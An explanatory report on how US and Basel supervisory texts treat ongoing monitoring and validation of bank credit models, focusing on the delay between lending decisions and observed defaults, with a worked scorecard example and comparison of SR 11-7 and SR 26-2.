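# What Regulators Require of Ongoing Model Monitoring in Banks, and How to Meet It When Outcomes Arrive Late

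## Models, outcomes and the wait between them

Before making a loan, a bank has to judge how likely the borrower is to repay. For many consumer loans, it uses a statistical model built from the records of past borrowers. Banks also use models to estimate losses on existing loans, to calculate how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) they need, and to identify card payments that look fraudulent. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, expect a bank to keep checking a model for as long as it relies on it. The most direct check is to compare the model's predictions with what happened. For loans, the bank often has to wait a year or more to make that comparison, and it keeps lending in the meantime.

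### What counts as a model, and who looks after it

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. This definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, such as "decline anyone under 18". The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI systems but covers other machine-learning models. SR 26-2 replaced the Federal Reserve's 2011 *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which had a wider definition that did not require a model to be complex.

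Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong model, or on a sound model used where it doesn't apply. If a lender expects 4% of its borrowers to default and 8% do, it has charged too little interest. A lender may do as badly by applying a sound credit-card model to car loans.

A lending scorecard is a simple kind of model. In *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter for bank examiners whose text dates from March 2007, the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) describes how modellers build one. They take a sample of past accounts, usually with at least 1,000 good and 1,000 bad, and look for the facts in the application or credit report that best separate the two groups. Applicants earn points for each fact, perhaps more for ten years with one employer than for six months. The points add up to a score, and the bank lends to applicants who reach a cut-off. Because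 the modellers need loans old enough to have turned out well or badly, a scorecard is already somewhat out of date when the bank starts using it.

Developers build the model, and the lending business uses it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives its examiners a checklist in *Retail Lending* (2021) that includes whether each model has an owner who answers for its use and performance. Validators then check whether the model is sound and performs as intended. They need some independence from the developers, which under SR 11-7 generally meant having no stake in whether the model passed.

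Validation begins before a model's launch and continues afterwards. Ongoing monitoring is the set of checks that a bank repeats while the model is in use. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Back-testing is outcomes analysis on a period that the developers did not use to build the model. It covers the same horizon as the forecast, so testing a 12-month forecast requires 12 months of later data.

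### Supervisors, guidance and binding rules

Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The OCC supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The FDIC supervises the other state-chartered banks. Validating a bank's models is the job of its management, as the FDIC tells its examiners, and none of the agencies does it. The FDIC's examiners review selected parts of the validation work and judge its quality.

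Regulations from these agencies have the force of law, including the capital regulations for banks that use their own risk estimates. Supervisory guidance, such as SR 26-2, is not law and describes what the agency generally regards as good practice. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), a rule that binds the Federal Reserve, prohibits examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance.

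Guidance still matters because poor model management can lead to "unsafe or unsound practices", which the law forbids and which the agencies warn in SR 26-2 that they may act against. The OCC and FDIC gave that phrase a binding definition in August 2026, which the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises. The practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already materially harmed the bank's finances, or be likely, if it continues, to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. A matter requiring attention, which is a formal criticism short of enforcement, requires only that such harm could reasonably be expected or that the bank has broken a banking law.

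The rule took effect on 2 November 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join it but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). An examiner would struggle to raise a formal criticism over a neglected scorecard for a tiny product, but could do so if the scorecard were used for a large share of the bank's lending.

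### One scorecard and its calendar

Suppose a lender starts using a new personal-loan scorecard on 1 January 2026 and grants 5,000 loans a month. It sorts the borrowers by score into five equal bands and predicts a default rate for each.

| Score band | Predicted 12-month default rate | Loans per month | Predicted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
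| 3 | 2.8% | 1,000 | 28 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1,000 | 15 |
| 5 (safest) | 0.7% | 1,000 | 7 |
| All | 4% | 5,000 | 200 |

The **outcome** is the real event that a model predicts. Machine-learning papers call it the label or the ground truth. Here the outcome is default, which the lender defines as a payment 90 days past due within 12 months of the loan. Lenders choose their own definitions, but 90 days past due is a common one. The FDIC lists it among the usual signs of a bad account in lending to people with good credit. The OCC has examiners check that banks classify instalment loans as "substandard" at 90 days past due and write off unsecured ones at 120.

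The 12 months are the **performance window**, the time after a decision within which the lender counts the outcome. Its length is also a choice. FICO scores, which US credit bureaus sell to lenders, rank people by their risk of serious delinquency over 24 months. A longer window catches more of the defaults that will eventually happen, but the lender has to wait longer for the results.

**Outcome delay** is the time between a decision and the moment its outcome is known, and it depends on how the loan turns out. For example, a lender might make a loan on 15 January 2026, with the first monthly instalment due on 15 February, and use a 12-month window to see whether it becomes 90 days past due. If the borrower never pays, the loan is 90 days past due on 16 May, so the lender knows the outcome after four months. If the borrower pays every instalment, the lender cannot count the loan as good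 until 15 January 2027. If the borrower pays through October and then stops, the loan will not be 90 days past due until February 2027, after the window has closed, so it counts as good. Because the lender learns of defaults before it can confirm successes, a default count taken partway through the window can only stay level or rise.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between decision and outcome the "blind period". *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts it at 12 to 36 months for credit models and 30 to 180 days for fraud models.

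A **cohort**, or vintage, is all the loans that a lender grants in one month, tracked as a group. Lenders compare each cohort with earlier ones at the same age. The January 2026 cohort has 5,000 loans. The lender granted the last of them on 31 January 2026, so the cohort's last windows close at the end of January 2027. The February cohort closes a month later. The lender has a full year of complete cohorts only when the December 2026 cohort closes at the end of December 2027. It can then compare the 2,400 defaults predicted among the year's 60,000 loans with the actual defaults.

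In early December 2026, therefore, no cohort is complete, although the lender has used the model to grant some 55,000 loans. About 19,000 of these were granted after the first days of August and cannot yet meet the lender's definition of default, because a borrower needs roughly four months to miss a first instalment and fall 90 days behind. By the time the January cohort is complete, the lender will have used the model to grant 65,000 loans. Even if the developers had built the model with no delay before launch, the newest loans with a full 12-month history dated from the start of January 2025, so they will be two years old at the first full back-test.

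For the applicants it turned down, the lender will never see an outcome at all.

### Ranking, calibration and drift

Once the January outcomes are in, the lender can check whether the model ranked borrowers correctly by risk and whether its predicted default rates were right. Good **rank-ordering** means that band 1 defaults more often than band 2, band 2 more often than band 3, and so on. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Good **calibration** means that predicted rates are close to actual ones, so about 100 of the 1,000 borrowers in band 1 default.

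A model can rank borrowers correctly even when its predicted default rates are wrong. If the default rate in every band turned out to be double the prediction, the cohort would produce 400 defaults instead of the 200 the lender expected. The bands would still be in the right order, and AUC, calculated from the five bands, would be 0.74, compared with the 0.73 implied by the predictions. A lender that monitored only AUC would miss the doubling of defaults. Conversely, if every band defaulted at 4%, the overall forecast would be exactly right, but the score would be useless for telling borrowers apart.

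The FDIC gives its examiners an example of lost calibration in which a credit bureau's chart shows that 1 in 20 consumers with a given score will go bad, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. A milder but large-scale case appears in loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on its 2013 loans and tested them on its 2016 loans. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their probabilities were too low, and shifting them all upward by a single adjustment removed most of the error. The researchers could not establish from the public data why the rate had risen. They had the 2016 outcomes, which a lender in mid-2016 would not yet have had.

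A model usually goes wrong because the world changes after it is built, and how soon anyone can notice depends on what changed. **Input drift** is a change in the kind of cases that reach the model. Suppose the lender starts taking applications through a price-comparison website in June, and by July the share of its borrowers in band 1 has risen from 20% to 30% while the share in band 5 has fallen from 20% to 10%. The average predicted default rate rises from 4% to 4.9%. The lender can see this the same week from the applications alone, and the scorecard may still predict the right default rate for every band.

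**Concept drift** is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Suppose instead that rents rise sharply, so that people with the same income, debts and payment record as last year's borrowers now default twice as often. The applications and scores look the same as before, and the average predicted default rate is still 4%, but the true rate is 8%. Statistical papers write X for what the lender knows about an applicant and Y for the outcome, so input drift is a change in P(X) and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Solozobov points out that a bank can observe input drift without outcomes but needs outcomes to observe concept drift. If the distribution of X has not changed, no test on X will detect the concept drift, however sensitive the test is. Real changes often combine both kinds of drift. For example, new borrowers from a comparison website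 may well behave differently from old ones with the same score.

### What the lender needs to know in December 2026

With 55,000 loans on its books and no complete cohort, the lender has to settle three things.

What a lender must check depends on which texts apply to it, among them US supervisory guidance, the Basel standards for bank capital (which countries turn into their own law) and several other regimes. It also depends on whether those texts call for outcome data the lender cannot yet have, as Solozobov maintains they do.

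With applications, scores and a few months of repayments in hand, a bank can benchmark its scorecard, which means comparing it with another model or data source. The FDIC was already recommending this to examiners in 2007 because it gives an earlier reading than back-testing. But a gap between the scorecard and the benchmark does not show which of them is wrong.

While a bank waits for outcomes, it can keep lending on the same terms, lower its limits, or send more applications to a human reviewer. Whichever it chooses, it will be acting on incomplete evidence and will need a record of its reasons that still makes sense to a validator or an examiner when the outcomes are in.

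## US supervisory guidance from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that had applied to US banks since April 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13, and the FDIC in its own letter. The new guidance is shorter, concerns mainly large banks and leaves far more to each bank's judgement. Among other things, the agencies dropped a passage on models whose outcomes take a long time to arrive.

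The lender launched its scorecard on 1 January and had granted nearly 18,000 loans by 17 April, when SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7. None of those loans was yet old enough to meet the lender's definition of default, so it will carry out its first back-test under SR 26-2, although it began monitoring the scorecard under SR 11-7.

### What SR 11-7 expected of banks

The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote SR 11-7 together, and the OCC (2011) issued it as Bulletin 2011-12. The FDIC adopted it in 2017 for banks with at least $1 billion in assets, and for smaller banks whose use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

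The agencies built the guidance around "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by informed people with the motive, skill and standing to get it changed. Most of that challenge was to come through validation, which had three elements: an evaluation of the model's conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis.

Conceptual soundness concerns the quality of a model's design. Validators were to review the evidence for the chosen method and variables, and to consider whether the development data resembled the bank's own customers. They were also to change the inputs slightly and see how much the output moved. A model would be unstable if, for example, a 1% change in an applicant's income moved the applicant by two score bands. Validators can do all of this before launch, and the agencies wanted them to do it again whenever the bank materially changed the model.

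Under SR 11-7, ongoing monitoring began when a bank put a model into use. It was meant to confirm that the bank had installed the model correctly, was using it as intended and was getting the performance it expected, and to show whether new products, customers or market conditions called for a different model. The agencies asked for process verification, benchmarking and an analysis of overrides.

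Process verification checks that the data and the code are correct. For example, a credit bureau might start sending a zero instead of a blank when it has no file on someone. If the scorecard treats the zero as "no missed payments", applicants with no credit history would get the same points as applicants who have never missed a payment. The lender can find this error in the first week by comparing incoming data with the bureau's documentation.

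The agencies suggested vendors' models and credit bureau data as benchmarks, and wanted banks to investigate any difference between the model's results and the benchmark's. They also warned against relying too much on agreement between the two. Two scorecards built on loans from before a sharp rise in rents will still agree afterward, and both will underestimate defaults.

An override is a person's decision to ignore, alter or reverse a model's output, for example when a loan officer approves an applicant who doesn't meet the scorecard's cutoff. Banks were to record the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. If overrides were frequent, or consistently did better than the model, the model probably needed revision. A lender can count overrides in the first month, but it can't tell whether the loan officers were right until the loans mature.

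The agencies recommended a range of tests for outcomes analysis, since some measure rank-ordering well and others measure calibration. In back-testing, banks were to compare actual outcomes with an expected range around the forecast. For the January cohort, the prediction is 200 defaults. If the loans default independently, chance alone would usually put the actual number between about 173 and 227. If 240 loans defaulted, the bank would have to look for a cause, which might be a factor missing from the model, a mistake in its form, or bad luck.

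When a model's results fell consistently outside limits the bank had set in advance, the bank was to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. Any adjustment was to be conservative and independently reviewed. Before switching to the adjusted model, the bank was to test the old and new versions side by side against actual outcomes.

Developers usually test a finished model on a holdout sample, which is data they set aside while building it. SR 11-7 called this an important part of development but no substitute for back-testing.

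### Annual reviews, scarce data and long horizons

Banks were to review each model at least once a year to decide whether it was working as intended and whether their validation work was sufficient. The review could simply affirm earlier work, so it was much lighter than a full validation, which the agencies recommended repeating "at some fixed interval" without specifying its length. The first annual review of the lender's scorecard would have been due by 1 January 2027, the first day on which any of its loans completes a 12-month window, so the reviewers would have had to reach a view without a complete cohort.

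The 2011 guidance dealt with missing data in two places. Before launch, a bank might have too little data to validate a model properly, especially if the model was new or was being put to a new use. The bank was then supposed to document the gap, tell users and senior management, and limit the resulting uncertainty with compensating controls. For example, a lender that extended its personal-loan scorecard to car loans might cap the number of car loans it made each month until it had some data on how they performed.

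Under SR 11-7, a bank that lacked the data to back-test a model after launch was expected to pay even more attention to the model's limitations when deciding how to use it, and to keep senior management fully informed. In its 2011 covering letter, the Federal Reserve suggested adjusting the model's output, restricting its use or relying on other models.

SR 11-7 said banks should back-test models with long forecast horizons but, because the data would take so long to accumulate, should supplement the back-test with "evaluation over shorter periods". Banks were to use "early warning" metrics to measure performance from very shortly after the model's introduction, and to analyse the trend in performance over time. These tools were "not substitutes for back-testing", which the bank still had to carry out over the longer period, "but rather very important complements".

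The agencies did not define a "long" horizon or name any metric, but they placed the early-warning metrics under outcomes analysis and wanted them to measure performance. On a plain reading, a bank could not satisfy the passage by tracking input drift alone, because a shift in the mix of applicants does not show whether borrowers are repaying. It would have needed an early measure of repayment, such as the share of the January cohort that was 30 days behind by April.

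The passage is also relevant to Solozobov's argument that supervisory texts assume timely outcomes, because the agencies evidently knew in 2011 that some outcomes would arrive late.

### What the agencies changed in April 2026

In SR 11-7, issued in 2011, the agencies repeatedly wrote that banks "should" do things. In the guidance attached to SR 26-2, they use the word once, in a footnote on generative AI, and otherwise describe what "sound practice involves" or what banks "generally" do.

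The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. The 2011 definition included methods based partly or wholly on expert judgement, while the new one requires a method to be "complex", a word the agencies did not define. A scorecard only adds up points when it is used, but those points were set statistically, so the new definition's exclusion of simple arithmetic probably does not cover it. A bank could still argue that a scorecard with eight variables is not complex.

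The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. In 2011 the Federal Reserve addressed SR 11-7 to every banking organisation it supervised, and asked each to apply the guidance in keeping with its size and use of models. SR 26-2 may still be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or goes beyond traditional community banking. For example, it could be relevant to a $20 billion bank that lends mainly through its own machine-learning models.

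The amount of work an in-scope model requires depends on its materiality. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases materiality on the model's exposure (how much business depends on it) and its purpose. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and monitor its performance and any conditions that could make it material. Material models call for "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight".

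SR 26-2 sets no annual minimum for reviewing models. The timing, nature and frequency of validation vary with the model's purpose and method, how often the bank changes it, "data limitations, and other practical constraints". The frequency of monitoring reports depends partly on the availability of new data. A lender could reasonably wait to hold a full review of its scorecard until spring 2027, when two or three cohorts will be complete, instead of holding it in January, when none will be. It could also use the same wording to justify postponing the review for years.

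Validation still generally comes before first use. The agencies now give an urgent business need as an example of an exception, whereas the 2011 text cited a lack of data. When a model is used before validation, the bank should, much as before, consider the model's limitations, inform the people concerned, and choose controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

Under SR 26-2, ongoing monitoring means evaluating how far a model is performing as expected, given changes in products, customers, markets or the relevance of the data. The guidance no longer lists the checks. It omits process verification and the analysis of overrides, and mentions benchmarking only as one way to assess conceptual soundness. If a model deteriorates, the bank's own policy determines the response, which may include an overlay (a judgement-based adjustment to the model's output).

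The guidance on outcomes analysis changed most. Under SR 26-2, a bank's approach depends on the model's objectives, its methodology and "data availability". Back-testing appears once, as an example. Another example is testing during model development, which the agencies had said in 2011 could not replace a back-test. In December 2026 the lender could therefore count its developers' tests on older loans as outcomes analysis. Those tests would show that the scorecard worked on people who borrowed in 2024, but not whether it works on people who borrowed in 2026.

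| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that applies theory to turn data into estimates, even if the inputs are judgements | Complex quantitative methods only; excludes simple arithmetic, fixed rules, and generative and agentic AI |
| Banks concerned | All those the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and model use; the FDIC added a $1 billion threshold in 2017 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
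| Review of models in use | At least once a year | No minimum; depends on purpose, method, changes to the model and data limitations |
| Use before full validation | Document the gap, tell users and senior management, add compensating controls | Consider the limitations, tell relevant stakeholders, choose suitable controls |
| Ongoing monitoring | Process verification, benchmarking, analysis of overrides, repeated development tests | Evaluate whether the model performs as expected when conditions change |
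| Outcomes analysis | A range of tests, including back-testing over the full forecast horizon | Form depends on objectives, method and data availability; back-testing is one option |
| Tests during development | No substitute for back-testing | One form of outcomes analysis |
| Long forecast horizons | Back-test, and add early-warning metrics from shortly after launch | No passage |
| Board and senior management | Set the framework; board or delegates review policies each year | No separate duties |

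The agencies withdrew several other documents on the same day. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, lists among them the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. These had been among the most specific instructions an OCC examiner might use when reviewing a lender's scorecard.

### What force the guidance has

Unlike SR 11-7, SR 26-2 states that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. A footnote adds that the Federal Reserve and the other agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

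The sentence changed less than it might seem to, because the Federal Reserve's 2021 rule had already barred such criticism. The same footnote cites matching rules at the OCC and the FDIC. But the wording of SR 11-7 had remained, and in it the agencies referred to "supervisory expectations" and told banks to make their policies consistent with them. A compliance officer reading that in 2024 would have had good reason to treat it as an instruction.

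The binding rules on models have not changed. Large banks that calculate capital from their own risk estimates must still meet the validation requirements in the capital regulations, and lenders that use credit scores must still comply with Regulation B, the federal fair-lending rule. Breaking either rule violates the law, regardless of what the guidance says about supervisory criticism.

For most lending models, the question is whether weak monitoring amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice, which under the OCC and FDIC definition depends on material harm. Suppose the lender never checks its scorecard, and 4,800 of its 60,000 loans for 2026 default, double the prediction. If the average loan is $10,000, the 2,400 extra defaults put up to $24 million at risk before recoveries. That would be a serious loss for a bank with $100 million of capital, but it is less than 0.5% of capital at a bank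 with $5 billion, where an examiner would find it hard to call the neglect unsafe.

Outcome delay also makes the examiner's job harder. An examiner who doubts the scorecard in December 2026 has no complete cohort to cite as proof of harm, and must argue from early payment data or from the absence of any checks. A matter requiring attention is easier to justify, because the examiner only has to show that material harm could reasonably be expected.

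### The argument over the lighter text

The agencies justify the change by arguing that a practice that suits one bank may be ineffective at another that has different risks or uses a model for a different purpose. A detailed list of good practices tends to turn into a checklist, and a small bank then pays for validation that its models do not need.

There is some evidence that this had happened. In Bulletin 2025-26, the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year and should not be read that way. SR 11-7 had never required annual validation. The agencies had asked for an annual review, which could be brief, and had repeatedly told banks to match their efforts to their size and risk. The OCC probably issued the clarification because bankers or examiners were reading the annual review as annual validation. This supports clearer wording,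 but it is weaker support for removing the annual review at the largest banks, which can easily afford it.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker, reports that the American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation. The article also presents the critics' case. It argues that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on complex models that underestimated how far losses would move together under stress, that nobody independent was in a position to challenge those models, and that SR 11-7 was the response. It accepts that the old framework did not suit large language models, but objects to removing it without replacing it.

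The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That conclusion did not make SR 11-7 binding on banks, because the Act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress and defines "rule" broadly enough to include some guidance. The article therefore goes too far in taking the conclusion to mean that the guidance carried full supervisory weight whatever its label.

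The crisis argument is better, and it applies to ordinary scorecards as well as to the valuation models of 2008. Default models look most accurate after several good years, when few borrowers have been under strain. SR 11-7 calls validation an important check in benign conditions, when "estimates of risk and potential loss can become overly optimistic". SR 26-2 omits this point.

Other critics worry more about the general weakening of examiners' powers. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for supervisory criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Model risk guidance is only a small part of that dispute, but the two changes reinforce each other, because banks now have less guidance on what to check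 and examiners need stronger grounds to object when a bank has checked very little.

For a lender waiting on outcomes, the removal of the early-warning passage is the hardest change to defend on grounds of proportionality. The lender already collects payments every month, so it can compare the early arrears of different cohorts with little extra work. SR 26-2 does not prevent a bank from keeping the 2011 passage as its own policy. A bank with long-horizon models would be sensible to do so, because the current guidance does not supply a written standard for the waiting period.

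### Generative AI, "Super Intelligence" and state examiners

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect banks to rely on their own risk management practices to decide what controls these systems need.

The exclusion can apply to one part of a lending process and not another. Suppose a lender uses a language model to read applicants' payslips and passes the income figure to its scorecard. SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but not the language model. If the language model starts misreading payslips, the scorecard will receive wrong incomes and give wrong scores. Under SR 11-7, checking the incoming data would have been part of process verification, which included verifying that inputs remained accurate. Under SR 26-2, the lender has to decide for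 itself whether the check is necessary.

The agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face the risks while they wait for definitive guidance. In May, the law firm Goodwin suggested in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) that the OCC would act soon.

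The OCC did so on 4 November, with a framework for its own examiners. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, takes its title from an executive order of autumn 2026. The OCC uses the term for the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", not just for systems that surpass human ability. A machine-learning scorecard therefore counts as Super Intelligence, but the OCC still applies the principles of Bulletin 2026-13 to it and considers the new framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

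The framework has sixteen components, ranging from data governance to cybersecurity. Its main principle is that controls could tighten as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

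The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the performance monitoring component. A bank may set its metrics, thresholds, reporting and escalation according to the potential consequences of the use, the system's autonomy, how much its results normally vary, and how fast it changes. Monitoring, including real-time observation, may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. An agent's average performance can be excellent even if it causes such harm, for example by sending one large payment to a fraudster after handling 10,000 payment queries correctly.

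Real-time observation suits an agent that makes payments, since some of its mistakes are visible at once. It is less useful for credit decisions, which the OCC includes among the activities the framework covers. A lender watching a generative system assess loan applications can see whether it followed its instructions, but not whether the borrowers will repay. If a vendor also replaces the underlying model every four months, the lender will have used three versions before the first cohort's repayment results are complete, and the back-test will evaluate a version it no longer uses.

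The framework is no more binding than SR 26-2. It sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it closely because it shows what examiners may ask about. In September, before the framework came out, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

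State regulators moved earlier than the OCC on AI. In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when they look at AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That month, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) contrasted the states' guide with the lack of a federal equivalent.

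PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) describes requests meant to find where a bank uses AI. A bank that reports using none could still have to produce its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update. Those records would help an examiner discover a new model in the bank's lending software, but the examiner would need the bank's monitoring results to learn whether the model predicts defaults correctly.

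## Basel rules for banks' own capital models

A scorecard that underestimates defaults leads a lender to underprice loans and lose money on them. The same error in a capital model also lets the bank hold less capital, which its shareholders may prefer until the losses occur. Supervisors therefore let a bank use a capital model only if it checks the model regularly, whereas the US agencies now describe checks on an ordinary scorecard as sound practice.

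Most banks calculate capital for credit risk with fixed weights for each type of loan. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank with its supervisor's permission instead puts its own estimates into a formula set by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that agrees the Basel standards. The conditions for using this approach are in chapter CRE36 of the Basel Framework, the Committee's *IRB approach* (2023).

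The bank may estimate up to three quantities. Probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, and exposure at default (EAD) is the amount owed at the time of default. For a €10,000 loan with a PD of 4% and an LGD of 60%, the expected loss is 4% × 60% × €10,000, or €240. The formula uses these three numbers to set capital against losses well above that figure. For loans to companies, a bank using the "foundation" version of the approach estimates only PD and uses values set by its supervisor for the other two. For retail loans, which include consumer loans, the bank must estimate all three.

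### What a bank accepts in return for permission

A bank must meet the conditions when it applies and for as long as it uses the approach. If it falls short, it must give its supervisor a plan for a timely return to compliance or show that the effect is immaterial. In the meantime, the supervisor considers whether the bank should hold extra capital, and can reconsider the bank's permission to use the approach if the plan fails.

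A bank applying to use its own capital models must have used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years. The ratings must also play an essential role in approving credit and managing risk, so the bank cannot build a model purely to calculate capital. This "use test" gives the bank a reason to want accurate ratings, since it will lose money on its lending if they are wrong.

Because of the same test, a lending scorecard and a capital model often overlap. If the lender were a euro-area bank with permission to use the IRB approach, and it treated the scorecard's five bands as the "pools" into which IRB banks sort retail loans, it would be using the scorecard both to decide who gets a loan and to help set the capital behind it. The bank would then have to meet all the supervisory requirements described below.

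### The validation paragraphs

Paragraphs 36.122 to 36.127 of the chapter cover validation. They begin with a general requirement for banks to have a robust system for checking the accuracy and consistency of their ratings and estimates, and to show the supervisor that it works.

Paragraph 36.123 requires back-testing. A bank must regularly compare the actual default rate in each grade or pool with its estimated PD, and show that the actual rate is within the expected range. Banks on the "advanced" version, which also estimate LGD and EAD, must do the same for those estimates. The comparison must use as long a history as possible, and the bank must update the analysis and its documentation at least once a year.

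The check applies to each grade because errors can cancel out in the total. If 130 of the 1,000 borrowers in band 1 defaulted instead of 100, and 20 in band 2 instead of 50, the cohort would still have the predicted 200 defaults, even though both bands had the wrong PD.

The scorecard predicts defaults over the next 12 months, whereas the PD in a capital model is a long-run average of one-year default rates. If the rates over five years were 3%, 3%, 3.5%, 4.5% and 6%, the PD would be 4%. Rates in some years will be above the average, so the 6% year alone doesn't show that 4% was wrong. To judge that, a bank needs several years of results or a view of where the economy is in its cycle.

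Under paragraph 36.124, banks must also use other quantitative tools and compare the results with relevant external data. They must assess their own rating systems on long data histories that cover a range of economic conditions, ideally at least one complete business cycle. Paragraph 36.125 bars banks from changing their tests with the economic cycle. For example, a bank could not compare its PDs with last year's defaults during a boom and then switch to a ten-year average when a recession starts.

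Paragraph 36.126 requires a bank to decide in advance how large a gap between its estimates and actual results would call the estimates into question, allowing for the business cycle. If results "continue to be higher than expected values", the bank must raise its estimates, but it has no duty to lower them when results are lower than expected.

The Committee doesn't say how long "continue" is. A bank that back-tests once a year could argue that a single bad result is not enough and wait another year before raising its PDs. That is harder to defend because another paragraph in the chapter requires estimates to reflect new data promptly.

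The last validation paragraph only encourages foundation banks to compare their actual LGDs and EADs with the supervisor's figures.

Some duties elsewhere in the chapter resemble those the US agencies dropped in April. IRB banks must vet a model's input data, identify overrides, and track how the overridden cases perform. Internal audit, or an equally independent function, must review the rating system every year. A bank must also review the missed payments in each retail pool at least once a year, which gives it some evidence from loans that have not yet defaulted.

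### Minimum years of data

The Committee sets a minimum length of history for each estimate. If a bank has a longer relevant history, it must use it.

| Estimate | Loans to companies and governments | Retail loans | When the actual value becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 5 years | 5 years | After one year |
| EAD | 7 years, ideally a full economic cycle | 5 years | At default |
| LGD | 7 years, ideally a full economic cycle | 5 years | When the bank stops recovering money |

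For PD, the data should cover a representative mix of good and bad years. The minimum number of years applies to at least one of the bank's data sources, so a bank with three years of its own records could combine them with a longer external series. A bank with less data, or less reliable data, must add a larger "margin of conservatism" to its estimates. For example, it might raise a PD of 4% to 4.6% and hold the extra capital until it has more evidence.

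These minimums are one way of dealing with outcome delay. Banks have to store enough detail about past borrowers to sort them again under a new rating system, so a bank that introduces a model in January can apply it to borrowers from five earlier years, whose outcomes it already has. This history still can't show whether the model suits people who borrowed last month. The Committee requires banks to demonstrate that old data are relevant to current and foreseeable conditions, but banks have to rely partly on judgement to do so.

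### How delay affects each estimate

A bank needs a year to test a PD, but that year does not have to start when the bank makes the loan. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, sets the method in its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019). The bank takes all customers not in default on the first day of a one-year period and counts how many default by the last day. All the results are therefore available at the end of the period, whatever the age of the loans.

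This method misses some early defaults. Suppose the bank tests by calendar year, and 800 of the 60,000 loans it makes in 2026 default before the end of December. The 2026 test excludes those borrowers because they were not customers on 1 January 2026, and the 2027 test excludes them because they are already in default on 1 January 2027. A scorecard that was especially bad at identifying people who never make a payment could pass both tests. A lender that follows monthly cohorts from the date of each loan, as in the running example, would catch the problem.

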